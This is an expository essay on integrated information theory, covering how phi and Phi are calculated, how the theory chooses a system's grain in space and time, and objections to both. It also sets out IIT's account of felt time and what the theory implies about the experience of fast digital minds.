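# Time grain, running speed and the amount of experience in integrated information theory

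## Integrated information theory and the question of fast minds

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. According to IIT, experience belongs to physical systems whose parts affect one another as a single whole, and the amount of experience a system has can be calculated from its possible changes of state. Suppose that a conscious process ran a thousand times faster, passing through the same sequence of states in a thousandth of the time. Would each second then contain a thousand times more experience, or the same amount in compressed form? The ratio between the two speeds is the speed factor, k, so here k = 1,000.

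Electronics makes large speed factors conceivable. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, reports that circuit boards can carry signals millions of times faster than neurons signal to one another, and can change their internal states billions of times faster than neurons react. His figures come from *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Hanson's chapter *Scales* gives the underlying numbers. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in one and a half trillionths of a second. Emulating a single neuron would take many switches. If it took 10,000, and energy and cooling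 were cheap enough, the emulation would still run about a million times faster than a brain and complete an eighty-year life in about 42 minutes.

These figures describe components, not a working emulation, but they still matter in ethics. As Mogensen points out, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021) count speed among the reasons why digital minds could come to have most of the well-being there will ever be. That argument depends on some way of converting speed into an amount of experience, and a theory that quantifies experience is an obvious place to look for one. However, IIT's own proponents doubt that computers have much experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, argue that present-day computers could come to do everything people do without experiencing anything. The question about speed still arises for any fast substrate, whether or not it is an ordinary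 computer.

### From experience to physical requirements

IIT starts from experience, whereas most scientific theories of consciousness start from the brain and ask how it gives rise to experience. IIT's proponents look for properties that every conceivable experience must have, called axioms, and translate each into a requirement on the underlying physical system, called a postulate. In IIT, existing physically means only having cause-effect power, which a thing has if something can change its state and its state can change something else. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) give the current list of postulates in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, roughly as follows.

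- Existence: the substrate of consciousness must have cause-effect power.
- Intrinsicality: it must have that power over itself.
- Information: in its current state, it must pick out one specific cause state and one specific effect state.
- Integration: it must do this as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts.
- Exclusion: it must do this as one definite set of units, neither more nor fewer, and with a definite size and time step.
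- Composition: subsets of its units must have causes and effects of their own inside the system, and the overlaps among these must form a structure.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, which covers an earlier version of the theory, uses a digital camera as an example of a system that lacks integration. The camera's photodiodes respond to light without affecting one another. The picture is informative to a person who looks at it, but the camera as a whole makes no difference to itself and so has no integrated information, however many pixels it has.

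A sceptic will want to question IIT's step from axioms to postulates. Albantakis and colleagues present it as an inference to a good explanation, which is weaker than a proof. For example, one can accept that experience exists but deny that it has causal power, as epiphenomenalists do. Exclusion is also less secure than the other axioms. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, consider it a reasonable assumption but the only axiom that introspection does not make obvious. This matters for fast minds because exclusion is the postulate that sets a conscious system's time step.

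### A system of two units

The smallest useful example has two units, A and B, each either on or off. At each update, A copies B's previous state correctly nine times out of ten, and B copies A's previous state correctly seven times out of ten. The example is invented, but the calculation follows the published formulas.

Everything IIT needs to know about this system fits into its transition probability matrix, a table with the probability of each next state for each present state:

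| Present state (A, B) | Next: off, off | Next: off, on | Next: on, off | Next: on, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| off, on | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| on, off | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| on, on | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

An experimenter could fill in the table by putting the system into each state many times and recording what followed. Watching the system run would not be enough, because the table also covers states it may never enter on its own.

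Now suppose that both units are on. The most likely next state is on-on, with probability 0.63. If the present state were chosen at random, the probability of on-on would be 0.25. The pair's current state therefore makes on-on much more likely. But does the pair have this effect as a whole, or do the two units produce it separately?

To find out, one cuts the system and measures the damage. Cutting a connection means replacing the signal along it with a coin toss. Without the connection from A to B, B comes on only half the time, and the probability of on-on falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The loss is

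φ = 0.63 × log₂(0.63 / 0.45) ≈ 0.31.

The logarithm measures how much likelier the intact system makes the outcome than the cut one does. The factor of 0.63 in front reduces this value when the outcome is uncertain. Cutting the connection from B to A causes a larger loss, 0.53, because that connection is more reliable. Cutting both causes a loss of 0.84, or 0.42 per connection. The theory compares cuts by loss per possible connection, so that larger cuts do not score higher merely because of their size. The weakest point is therefore the connection from A to B, and the loss there, 0.31 ibits ("intrinsic bits"), is the pair's system integrated information, φs.

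The calculation uses the weakest point because a system is only as unified as that point allows. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) also explains why the cuts have a direction. If a unit receives signals from the rest of a system but sends none back, cutting it off in both directions would do damage and make it look like part of the system, whereas cutting only its outputs does no damage and shows that it isn't. For the same reason, the full calculation also runs backwards, measuring how strongly the current state points to a particular past state, and φs is the lower of the two results. In this example they are equal.

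Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, revise the theory by adding another ceiling on φs. They argue that a system with only one possible next state makes no difference to itself, because it has no alternatives. On the effect side, the new ceiling is −log₂ of the selected state's probability. Here that is 0.67, so φs stays at 0.31. If A and B copied each other perfectly, the ceiling and φs would both be zero, whereas the 2022 formula would give that pair the highest φs two units can reach.

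The next step is to compare the φs of overlapping sets of units. A alone has a φs of zero because its next state depends on B, not on itself, and the same is true of B. The pair therefore has a higher φs than either unit alone. If its φs is also higher than that of every larger set that overlaps with it, the pair is a complex, which IIT takes to be a substrate of consciousness. A larger set does not always have a higher φs. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, one pair has a φs of 0.17, compared with 0.06 for one of its members and 0.13 for all three units together. That pair is the complex, and the remaining unit counts as background even though the trio is also integrated.

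The amount of experience enters only at this point. The composition postulate requires checking every subset of the complex for its own causes and effects. Because A is on, it is more likely that B was on a moment ago and that B will be on a moment later. IIT calls such a link between a cause and an effect a distinction. This one has an integrated information of 0.34, the smaller of the values for its cause and its effect. B has a matching distinction about A, also 0.34. A and B together add nothing to what they do separately, so there is no third distinction. IIT also includes relations, which are overlaps among causes and effects. A's cause and A's effect both concern B being on, which makes a relation worth 0.34, and B has a matching relation. The two distinctions and two relations form the cause-effect structure, and IIT identifies an experience with such a structure. Their values add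 up to the structure integrated information, Φ, which is about 1.36 ibits.

### Selecting a system and measuring its experience

φs and Φ do different jobs. φs selects: it determines which units form a conscious system and also, by a comparison across possible sizes and time steps, at what grain. Φ gives the quantity of consciousness once the selection is over.

Systems with the same φs can have very different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues compare three small machines that each count eight inputs before producing an output. All three have three internal units and go through the same cycle of eight overall states. Two of them have a φs of 2 ibits, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third has a φs of zero and splits into two separate complexes. These machines are fully deterministic, so the 2025 revision would reduce φs to zero for all of them, but noisy systems can differ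 in Φ even more. A ring of six units, each copying its neighbour, has a Φ of 7.65. Six units in the same state, connected as a lattice with different roles for different units, have a Φ of 6,747. The ring has six simple distinctions and a handful of relations, whereas the lattice has 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations among them.

Under IIT, "the same conscious process, only faster" has to mean that the transition probabilities among corresponding units are the same. The same behaviour and the same succession of overall states are not enough, since the three counting machines share both. A fast machine that merely reproduced a slow brain's outputs would therefore not test how running speed affects the amount of experience.

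Researchers dispute whether Φ measures the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues point out that the Φ of a grid of inactive logic gates grows without limit as the grid gets bigger, although the experience would be of an unchanging empty space. They conclude that a high Φ does not simply mean more consciousness, and they would describe conscious states along several dimensions instead. They also object that Φ has no definite value for real systems such as brains, because the formulas require the probability of the next state given the present state alone, and at many grains a brain's next state also depends on its earlier history. Researchers have calculated Φ only for toy networks like the ones above. Any answer IIT gives about fast minds therefore applies to idealised models and has to be extended to real machines by argument.

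### Three questions in one

φs and Φ describe a system in a particular state and are measured in ibits, not ibits per second. The transition probability matrix describes the change from one update to the next without specifying whether an update takes a millisecond or a year. Tononi and Boly accordingly describe an experience as a structure that exists "here and now", not as a process that unfolds. Similarly, the amount of detail in one frame of a film doesn't determine the frame rate or the length of the film. Φ can be recorded repeatedly, and Barrett and colleagues suggest using its mean over a period to measure the average intensity of consciousness. But this mean doesn't give a total over time, because an hour and a year at the same constant Φ have the same mean.

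So the question about the thousandfold speed-up is really three questions, and IIT's formulas address only one of them directly.

Φ measures how much experience a single state has. Running a system faster might leave Φ unchanged, or it might alter Φ by changing which units and which time step maximize φs.

The value of Φ for a single state does not determine how many experiences occur in a second. That number depends on when one experience ends and the next begins, and it is not obvious that every update of the system brings a new one.

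How much each experience counts in a sum of welfare is an ethical question. Someone who accepted every equation in IIT would still have to decide whether a very brief pain counts as much as a longer one with the same Φ, and whether to measure a pain's length by the clock or by how long it feels.

An example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose a slow mind has ten experiences per second, each lasting a tenth of a second and each with a Φ of 100. Now suppose the mind runs 1,000 times faster, its experiences speed up by the same factor, and Φ stays the same. It then has 10,000 experiences per second. If each experience counts for its Φ regardless of length, the total per second is 1,000 for the slow mind and 1,000,000 for the fast one. If each counts for its Φ multiplied by its length in seconds, the total is 100 for both.

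## How the theory chooses the size and time step of a system's units

The units and time step of the two-unit system in the previous section were given, but those of a real system are not. One can divide a brain into regions, neurons, synapses or molecules, and as Albantakis and colleagues point out, any of these could update over minutes, seconds, milliseconds or microseconds. Each choice gives a different transition probability matrix and so, in general, a different φs. IIT assigns a Φ only to the selected units and time step, so one has to identify these before arguing about fast minds.

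The rule is to try every grain and keep the one with the highest φs. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives the current procedure for doing this. It starts from micro units, the finest parts that anyone could observe and manipulate, each of which is either on or off. A macro unit groups several micro units, several successive updates, or both. Its update grain is the clock time that one of its states covers, counted in micro updates.

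### The search, step by step

1. Write down the transition probability matrix of the micro units.
2. List the groups of micro units that could serve as macro units.
3. For each group, pick a number of updates and a mapping, which is a rule that sorts every possible sequence of micro states over those updates into "on" or "off".
4. Derive the transition probability matrix of the macro units from that of the micro units.
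5. Calculate φs for every system that these units can form. Among systems that share any micro unit, keep the one with the highest φs.

The number of possible mappings makes the search enormous. A single neuron, treated as one micro unit, can go through eight sequences of states over three updates. One mapping counts the macro unit as on if the neuron fired at least twice, and another counts it as on if the neuron fired at the last update. There are 254 mappings in all, excluding the two that assign the same state to every sequence. Two units have 14 mappings over one update and 65,534 over two. For one unit over 30 updates, the number of mappings has more than 300 million digits.

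When deriving the macro matrix, one sets a macro unit to "off" by putting its micro parts through every sequence that counts as off, weighting the sequences equally, and then records what follows. Units outside the system start in their actual current state. Marshall and colleagues also replace certain connections with noise, because a route by which one macro unit affects another only through the micro parts inside a third would otherwise count twice, once as an influence between units and once as part of the third unit's internal workings.

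The theory limits macro units to two states because a unit with ten states would need internal machinery to distinguish them, and that machinery belongs to the micro level. Counting it at the macro level would attribute to the coarse description causal power that it doesn't have.

A macro state depends on a window of past micro updates that slides forward with every micro update, so a unit with an update grain of eight micro updates can still change its state at each of them. The units of one complex can also have different grains. Under the formal definition, one unit could update over two steps and another over five, although Marshall and colleagues also write that only one time scale matters to the conscious subject.

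### What counts as a unit

A group of micro units can serve as a macro unit only if its φs is above zero and higher than that of any system one could build from its parts at the same or a finer time step. Marshall and colleagues call such a group "maximally irreducible within".

An example of the condition uses four micro units, each with a φs of 0.024 by itself. If two of them have no connection, their joint φs is zero, so they can't count as one unit. If they are connected very weakly, so that one being on raises the other's chance of coming on by one percentage point, their joint φs is 0.005. They still don't qualify, because each has a higher φs alone. When the connection raises the chance by 25 points, the pair qualifies.

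The condition concerns only what is inside a unit, so the unit can belong to larger groups with a higher φs. It must belong to at least one, since the complex is such a group. An earlier version of the theory did not test units this way and instead cut systems through the middle of their macro units. Marshall and colleagues reject this because, if the system really consists of macro units, there is nothing inside them for the system's own cuts to divide.

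### Does a definite grain have to be the grain with the highest φs?

IIT selects among candidates using what its proponents call the principle of maximal existence, which says that when several candidates share parts, the one that exists is the one that exists the most. φs measures how far something exists as a single thing, so the theory selects the candidate with the highest φs. Without some such principle, a brain might contain three subjects made of the same neurons, with time steps of 20, 30 and 31 milliseconds.

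The idea is nearly as old as the theory. Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, traces it to a 2004 paper in which Tononi asked why consciousness has the spatial and temporal scale it has, and answered that it is the scale at which the system integrates the most information. The second chapter of Hoel's dissertation is an early version of a paper he published the same year with Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi. Before this work, he notes, researchers had calculated integrated information only at a single scale, so nobody had shown that its maximum could lie above the finest scale.

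The exclusion axiom used to include speed. In an encyclopedia article, Tononi (2015) stated it as the claim that an experience has one definite content and flows at one definite speed. The current axiom is only that experience is definite, that it is "this whole". Tononi and Boly illustrate it with the visual field, which has a border and does not extend behind one's head. Grain now follows from the postulates instead. The substrate has to be definite, so its units must be definite too, including their size and their updates.

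There is a good reason for the change, whether or not it motivated the theory's proponents. Albantakis and colleagues list temporal flow among the properties that an experience can lack. An experience that doesn't flow has no speed, so a definite speed cannot be a property of every conceivable experience. The drawback is that introspection can't test the present claim about grain, which is an inference about the substrate. Someone who accepted the 2015 axiom could at least try to check by introspection whether experience has a speed.

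If every experience is definite and its substrate must therefore have exactly one grain, some fact about the system must single out that grain, but that fact need not be a maximum of φs. Selecting the finest grain with any integration at all, or the grain with the highest Φ, would also give a definite grain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees with IIT that the system's own organization must determine the grain, but names integrated information as only one of several criteria that could select it and calls the choice among them an open question.

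IIT's proponents would answer that the other criteria are arbitrary, whereas φs measures existence itself. That is an advantage if one accepts the measure. However, the principle of maximal existence has an odd consequence. Although φs comes in degrees, a grain with a slightly lower φs than its rival does not exist for itself at all, rather than existing slightly less. Close rivals are plausible, since *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) found that one system can have local peaks of integrated information at several scales. An exact tie would be worse, because a complex must have a strictly higher φs than every overlapping candidate, so neither of the tied grains would qualify.

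The definiteness of experience supports the claim that a system has one grain, but the principle of maximal existence is needed to determine which grain that is. Someone could accept all of IIT's axioms and still reject this principle.

### Why a coarser grain can have a higher φs

Ignoring detail doesn't sound like a way to find more causal power. Hoel's simplest example shows how it can be. Four units, A, B, C and D, are all off. A and B each take input from C and D, and C and D each take input from A and B. A unit comes on for certain if both its inputs are on, and otherwise it comes on three times in ten:

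| C and D now | Chance that A comes on | Chance that B comes on |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| off, on | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| on, off | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| on, on | 1 | 1 |

Now group A and B into one macro unit, α, and C and D into another, β, and count each macro unit as on only when both its parts are on. If β is off, A and B come on together with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The new matrix is:

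| β now | α next: off | α next: on |
|---|---|---|
| off | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| on | 0 | 1 |

Most of the noise is gone, so off usually leads to off and on to on. Hoel calculates an integrated information of 0.11 for the four micro units and 0.6 for the two macro units. These are not values of today's φs or Φ, because he used an earlier version of IIT in which one quantity, then written Φ, was used both to select the system and to measure its consciousness. The macro system has fewer possible states, which by itself would lower its integrated information. But the selectivity of each unit's effects rises from 0.09 to 0.37, on a scale that ends at 0.5, and this outweighs the effect of having fewer states.

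Grouping can also remove overlap between causes, even in a system without noise. In another of Hoel's examples, six units form a ring of perfectly reliable AND gates, each of which comes on only if both its inputs are on. Three of the four input patterns turn a gate off, so these causes overlap, and little can be inferred about the past from a gate that is off. Grouped in pairs, the same gates form a ring of three macro units that copy one another, so a macro unit can be off only if the one it copies was off. The integrated information rises from 0.19 to 0.83. This result no longer holds under the 2025 revision of φs described in the previous section, because a system without alternatives now has a φs of zero, and these gates have no alternatives at either grain.

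In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to how such comparisons weight the states. He thinks the probabilities of the macro states should follow from those of the micro states, but in Hoel's four-unit example they don't. If the four joint states of C and D are equally likely, β is on a quarter of the time, but in the macro calculation it is on half the time.

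If each micro state of C and D has the same weight, their state gives an observer 0.574 bits of information about the next state of A and B. Describing the system in terms of α and β with the same weights also gives 0.574 bits. The figure rises to 0.776 bits only when β is on half the time, so the entire gain in this measure comes from the reweighting. Coarse-graining didn't uncover information that the micro description had missed. Integrated information also depends on what the cuts do, so these figures don't show that Hoel's result for the whole system comes from the weights alone.

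Marshall and colleagues deliberately weight the macro states equally. A macro unit can only be on or off within its system, and in their view the micro states behind those two states belong to a different grain. This position is consistent, but it makes which candidate "exists the most" depend partly on a convention about weights. Someone who shares Aaronson's view of that convention has no reason to accept the result.

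### A coarser step in time

Hoel reports that integrated information can peak at a coarser time step as well as at a coarser spatial grain. This can happen, for example, because influences take time to arrive. Two units that communicate through others may have no effect on each other within a single update. A lone micro unit, however, never gains from a longer step, because its noise builds up from one update to the next.

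Here is an invented example that follows the procedure in *Intrinsic units*. A signal goes from A through a relay, R, to B, and from B through another relay, Q, back to A. Each unit copies the one before it correctly nine times out of ten, and all four are on. Consider A and B as the system, with R and Q as background. (Each of the pair needs a φs above zero to count as a unit, so give each a slight tendency to keep its own state, too slight to affect the figures below.)

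After one update, A's new state depends on Q and B's on R. The present states of A and B make no difference, so every row of the matrix is the same:

| Present state (A, B), one update | Next: off, off | Next: off, on | Next: on, off | Next: on, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Cutting the pair in two changes nothing, so its φs is zero.

Over two updates, the signal from A has time to go through R to B. It arrives correctly if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If each macro unit takes its state from the last of the two updates, the matrix becomes:

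| Present state (A, B), two updates | Next: off, off | Next: off, on | Next: on, off | Next: on, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| off, on | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| on, off | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| on, on | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

This is close to the matrix of the directly connected pair in the previous section, and the same calculation applies. Cutting the path from A to B leaves B on half the time, so

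φs = 0.67 × log₂(0.82 / 0.50) ≈ 0.48.

At three updates with the same kind of mapping, φs falls back to almost zero, because by then A's signal has gone past B to Q. Of these three step lengths, two updates gives the pair its highest φs.

This is not enough to make the pair a complex, because the relays are micro units too, and the loop of all four has its own φs at a step of one update. The search compares sets of units and time steps together, so a set whose φs peaks at a long step can be ruled out by another set with a higher φs at a short step.

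Marshall and colleagues give an example in which a system with a time step of two updates has a higher φs than any set of micro units. Eight units, all on, form two mirror-image halves of four. In each half, two units roughly copy the other half's output unit, and the half's own output unit tends to come on if either of those two is on. A signal therefore takes two updates to get from one output unit to the other. The highest φs of any set of micro units is 0.135. Each half has a φs of only 0.030 on its own, but that is higher than the φs of any of its parts, so each half can serve as a macro unit. When the state of each half is read from its output unit over two updates, the two halves together have a φs of 1.118.

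Even with eight units, this analysis does not identify the maximum. There are about 10⁷⁷ mappings for four micro units over two updates, and the researchers tried one that looked promising. They say they would have to check all the other valid macro units and mappings to know whether 1.118 is the highest value. They did establish that the highest value is not at the micro grain.

### How the 2025 revision changes the winner

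Mayner and colleagues reran the smallest of these examples after adding their new ceiling on φs. Two units, A and B, behave like noisy AND gates, and both are off. Each comes on with probability p if at least one of them is off, and with probability 1 − p if both are on. If only a unit's neighbour is on, that probability is 0.01 higher, which weakly links the two units. The macro version treats the pair as one unit that is on only when both A and B are on.

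With p = 0.05, Marshall and colleagues had found a φs of 0.005 for the two micro units and 0.788 for the single macro unit, more than a hundred times as much. But the macro unit is almost perfectly predictable. When it is off, it stays off with a probability of 0.997, so the new ceiling is −log₂(0.997), or about 0.004. That is just below the micro value, so the grain changes from coarse to fine even though the system is the same.

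Mayner and colleagues then varied p. The macro unit has the higher φs only when p is between 0.096 and 0.5, the value at which the gates respond at random. Below 0.096, the micro units have the higher φs. A coarse grain still needs to remove noise to have an advantage, but if it removes too much, the system has no real alternatives left.

*Intrinsic units* was published in a journal after this revision but does not include the ceiling, so its other results need rechecking. The eight-unit system would keep its full 1.118 only if the selected next and previous states each had a probability of at most 0.46. It would still exceed the micro units' 0.135 if those probabilities were below about 0.91, provided that the two halves still qualified as units. That condition seems fairly easy to meet, but Mayner and colleagues did not recalculate this example.

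The revision matters for any claim about a particular system's grain, including the estimate of roughly 30 milliseconds that Marshall and colleagues suggest for the brain. Within a year, a change in one formula reversed the answer for the smallest system anyone had studied. The new formula may well be better, but the grain of consciousness evidently depends on mathematical details that the axioms don't settle in any obvious way.

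### Systems with memory

Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano objected in 2019 that IIT's formulas give no definite result for systems with memory, such as brains, and Barrett and colleagues renewed the objection in 2026. This matters for the choice of grain, because if φs is undefined at even one grain, one cannot compare all the grains and pick the one with the highest φs.

The relay example shows the problem. Suppose a neuroscientist can record A and B but doesn't know about R and Q. B's next state depends on A's state one update earlier, not on A's present state. A table of next states for each present state would vary with what A and B had been doing before.

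Barrett and colleagues consider two repairs. The first is to assume that all possible past histories are equally likely, but for some systems, such as a random walk, the result doesn't converge as the history gets longer. The second is to use whole future trajectories instead of the next state. This doesn't help with the cuts, which require the probabilities for one part of a system when the state of another part is unknown. If the system has memory, specifying probabilities for the unknown part's present state still isn't enough. They suggest that the only solution may be to define integrated information from the shape of the present state alone, which would be a very different theory.

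In the relay example, the memory appeared only because R and Q were left out. When they are included, the present state of all four units fixes the probabilities of the next state. IIT's procedure, set out in *Intrinsic units*, always starts with a complete matrix for the micro units, which are assumed to have no memory, and derives every macro matrix from it by a fixed recipe. The macro units may still have memory when the system runs by itself, but the recipe gives one definite matrix because it specifies how to weight the micro sequences behind each macro state. These sequences only have to be as long as the update grain, so the procedure doesn't require ever-longer histories.

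The recipe gives φs a definite value, but that value may not describe the system as it normally runs. In a running brain, some of the micro sequences behind a macro state are far more common than others, yet the recipe weights them all equally. IIT's proponents want equal weights because they think causal power depends on what would happen under every possible intervention. A critic can fairly reply that the theory then merely stipulates the probabilities.

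More importantly, the answer depends on starting from a complete, memoryless micro level, and nobody has the matrix for one. Marshall and colleagues accept that in practice their principles can only guide guesses about which units matter. According to Barrett and colleagues, no one has even investigated how to maximize over all grains of space, time and state. The memory objection therefore shows that nobody can find a grain of maximum φs in the brain from recordings of neurons alone. It doesn't rule out that such a grain exists, provided that the brain has a complete, memoryless micro level.

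### Continuous fields and the smallest time step

Physics has no obvious micro level of this kind. General relativity, electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics all describe continuous fields that change in continuous time, whereas IIT needs separate units that update in steps. Barrett and colleagues allow that space and time may be discrete at the Planck scale, far below anything experiments can reach, but note that IIT's proponents do not use this possibility to justify their discrete units. They would prefer to rewrite the theory for fields, particularly the electromagnetic field, with neurons giving that field its complex shape.

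Continuous quantities also cause problems in IIT's formulas. IIT gives all possible states of a system equal weight. This works for a unit that is either on or off, but not for a quantity that can take any value without limit, because a total probability of one can't be spread evenly over an infinite range. Barrett and colleagues give the example of the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which has no hard bounds. They also worry that integrated information might grow forever as such a quantity is divided into finer and finer states. The rule that every unit has exactly two states removes part of that worry, since no states can be added to a unit. But it doesn't settle how to build a continuous voltage out of parts that are only on or off.

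The reply from IIT is to assume that the substrate has a finite number of units and that there are smallest units, which update in discrete steps. A single update at the finest step is a tick. Tononi and Boly call the two assumptions finitism and atomism, and say they need them because minima and maxima might not exist otherwise. The series ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, for example, has no largest member, although it never reaches 1. If φs climbed like that as the time step shrank, every grain would have a lower value than some finer one, so there would be no maximum. With finitely many units and a limit on the length of the step, there is always a highest value, although two grains could still share it.

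So the assumption solves a mathematical problem for the theory, but that is not evidence that nature is built that way. Albantakis and colleagues present atomism as a methodological guideline and speak of the smallest units that "we can observe and manipulate". Taken literally, this would make the bottom level depend on human instruments, although the theory's grain is supposed to depend on nothing outside the system. Marshall and colleagues go further and hold that the micro matrix is the physical universe, not just a description of it. This removes the dependence on instruments but makes a much bolder claim about nature.

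The continuity objection seems the more serious of the two. Requiring a complete physical description to have no memory is not strange. In classical field theory, the state of the fields at one moment, including how fast they are changing, determines what comes next. Requiring a smallest time step is much stranger, and no established theory in physics includes one.

The assumption might still be harmless. Engineers model air as a grid of cells without believing that air is made of cells, and they trust the results if a finer grid gives nearly the same answer. The relay example passes a similar test. If each tick is one millisecond, the pair's φs peaks at two milliseconds. If the tick is then halved and each connection gets an extra relay, with every copy just reliable enough that two in a row are right nine times out of ten overall, the signal from A needs four ticks to reach B. It still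 arrives correctly 82% of the time, φs is still 0.48, and the grain is still two milliseconds.

But the test covers only the pair. The finer model contains four more relays, and each adds sets of units that could have a higher φs than the pair. We can trust the answer for a real system only if we know that the grain with the highest φs settles at some length of clock time as the tick gets shorter and there are more sets to compare. If it does, the smallest units are a convenience, and the time step of a conscious system doesn't depend on whether they exist. Otherwise, the time step depends on an unknown fact about the bottom level of physics.

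## Clock time and experienced time in the brain

Marshall and colleagues suggest that the brain's grain is about 30 milliseconds. If so, each experience depends on the state of certain neurons over 30 milliseconds, which is shorter than most single notes. This raises the question of how anyone can hear a melody.

When a person hears the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the three notes before it still seem to be there, as notes that have just gone by. The extended present is the short stretch of time that seems present within a single experience. Philosophers have called it the "specious present" since the 1880s.

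The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* distinguishes between the clock time an experience takes, its felt duration, and how long the subject judges it to have lasted. The three usually agree but can differ. People can misjudge how long an experience felt, and some animals may feel durations without being able to judge them. IIT's account of time concerns felt duration, but most of the experimental evidence consists of judgements of duration.

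### A chain with a direction

In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) offer an account of why time seems to flow. They take up William James's point that a succession of experiences is not an experience of succession. Three separate experiences of one note each wouldn't add up to hearing a tune, because the order of the notes has to be part of a single experience.

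In IIT, the temporal parts of an experience are called moments. The shortest is an instant and the longest is the whole extended present. Each moment seems to slip away from the now towards "the then". Moments overlap, the overlap of two moments is also a moment, and two overlapping moments make up a longer one. To explain this flow in IIT's terms, one has to find a system whose distinctions and relations are arranged in the same way.

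Their candidate is a chain of seven units, A to G. Each unit has a strong connection to its neighbour on the A side (weight 0.6), a weak one to its neighbour on the G side (0.1) and one to itself (0.3). Seven more units, outside the complex, feed sound into the chain and act as a delay line. A sound first switches on the input to G, and the activity then moves one place at a time to the input to A. G's state therefore reflects the latest sound and A's the oldest. Each unit's state is set by its own input, not by a signal passed along the chain, and the connections within the chain adjust quickly to support that state.

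Comolatti and colleagues then calculated which sets of units have causes and effects that don't reduce to those of their parts. Of the 127 possible sets, 79 do, so the chain has 79 distinctions. Here are three of them:

| Set of units | Its cause | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, E, F | D, E, F | C, D, E |
| B, C, D, E | C, D, E | B, C, D |
| B, C, D, E, F | C, D, E, F | B, C, D, E |

In every row the cause lies further towards G (the now) and the effect further towards A (the then). The effect of CDEF covers exactly the same units as the cause of BCDE, but the effect of BCDE shares only D with the cause of CDEF. One distinction therefore comes after the other, and swapping them would change the structure. The cause of BCDEF covers all the units in CDEF's cause and effect, and its effect covers all those in BCDE's, so BCDEF corresponds to a longer moment with BCDE as its earlier part and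 CDEF as its later part.

IIT explains the experience of space in a similar way, except that the connections have no preferred direction. In a grid connected this way, the cause and the effect of a set cover the same units, and the experience is of something extended that doesn't flow.

In Barrett and colleagues' simple explanation, an unbroken stretch of the chain contributes to the structure because splitting it would cut a connection, while a set with a gap can be split there without loss. But a chain of seven units has only 28 unbroken stretches, so at least 51 of the 79 computed distinctions must come from sets with gaps. B and D, for example, have no direct connection, but both influence C. Comolatti and colleagues base their account of flow on the unbroken stretches and leave out the rest. Their account is therefore incomplete, because IIT identifies an experience with the entire structure,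 and the other distinctions should make some difference to how time feels.

The calculation covers one small chain in one state. Comolatti and colleagues assumed that the chain belongs to a larger complex and that its units have an update grain of about 30 milliseconds. They did not search for the grain with the highest φs. They conjecture that the brain contains such chains and suggest looking in the parts of the cortex that specialise in sound, speech and music, but acknowledge that little is known about whether the chains exist or where.

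According to IIT, a chain of neurons contributes to experience only if it is part of the complex, so keeping track of time wouldn't be enough. Some neurons in the brainstem detect differences of microseconds between a sound's arrival at the two ears, but people don't experience those intervals.

### How 30 milliseconds can hold 210

Suppose D and G are on and the other five units are off. If each place in the delay line takes 30 milliseconds, G records a tone within the last 30 milliseconds. D is three places further back, so it records a tone between 90 and 120 milliseconds ago. Ignoring the time signals take to reach the brain, the seven units hold a trace of 7 × 30 = 210 milliseconds. The macro state that holds this trace takes up only 30 milliseconds, so the experience contains more time than its substrate occupies.

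Comolatti and colleagues call experienced time a structure and not a process. They mean that the flow of time consists in how the distinctions overlap at one update, so time can seem to flow without anything moving through the chain. The theory predicts that a single macro state is enough for an entire extended present. In principle a new structure exists at every tick, although consecutive structures would be nearly identical.

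The figure of 210 milliseconds appears nowhere in the cause-effect structure. If the delay line took 60 milliseconds per place instead, the same state of the chain would hold a trace of 420 milliseconds, but it would have the same distinctions and relations, and according to IIT the experience would be the same. The delay line, which is outside the complex, links felt time to clock time. The two should correspond in a well-adapted brain, because an animal whose sense of order and duration didn't fit events would do badly.

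Philosophers have long debated whether an experience of change must itself take time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* contrasts cinematic models, in which the contents of each moment of consciousness are static, with retentional models, in which they include change and succession. In extensional models, a present that feels half a second long unfolds over half a second of clock time. IIT's account is closest to the retentional view. Arstila, in *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, complains that such theories don't describe how the specious present brings about temporal experience. The directed chain is at least an attempt to describe this.

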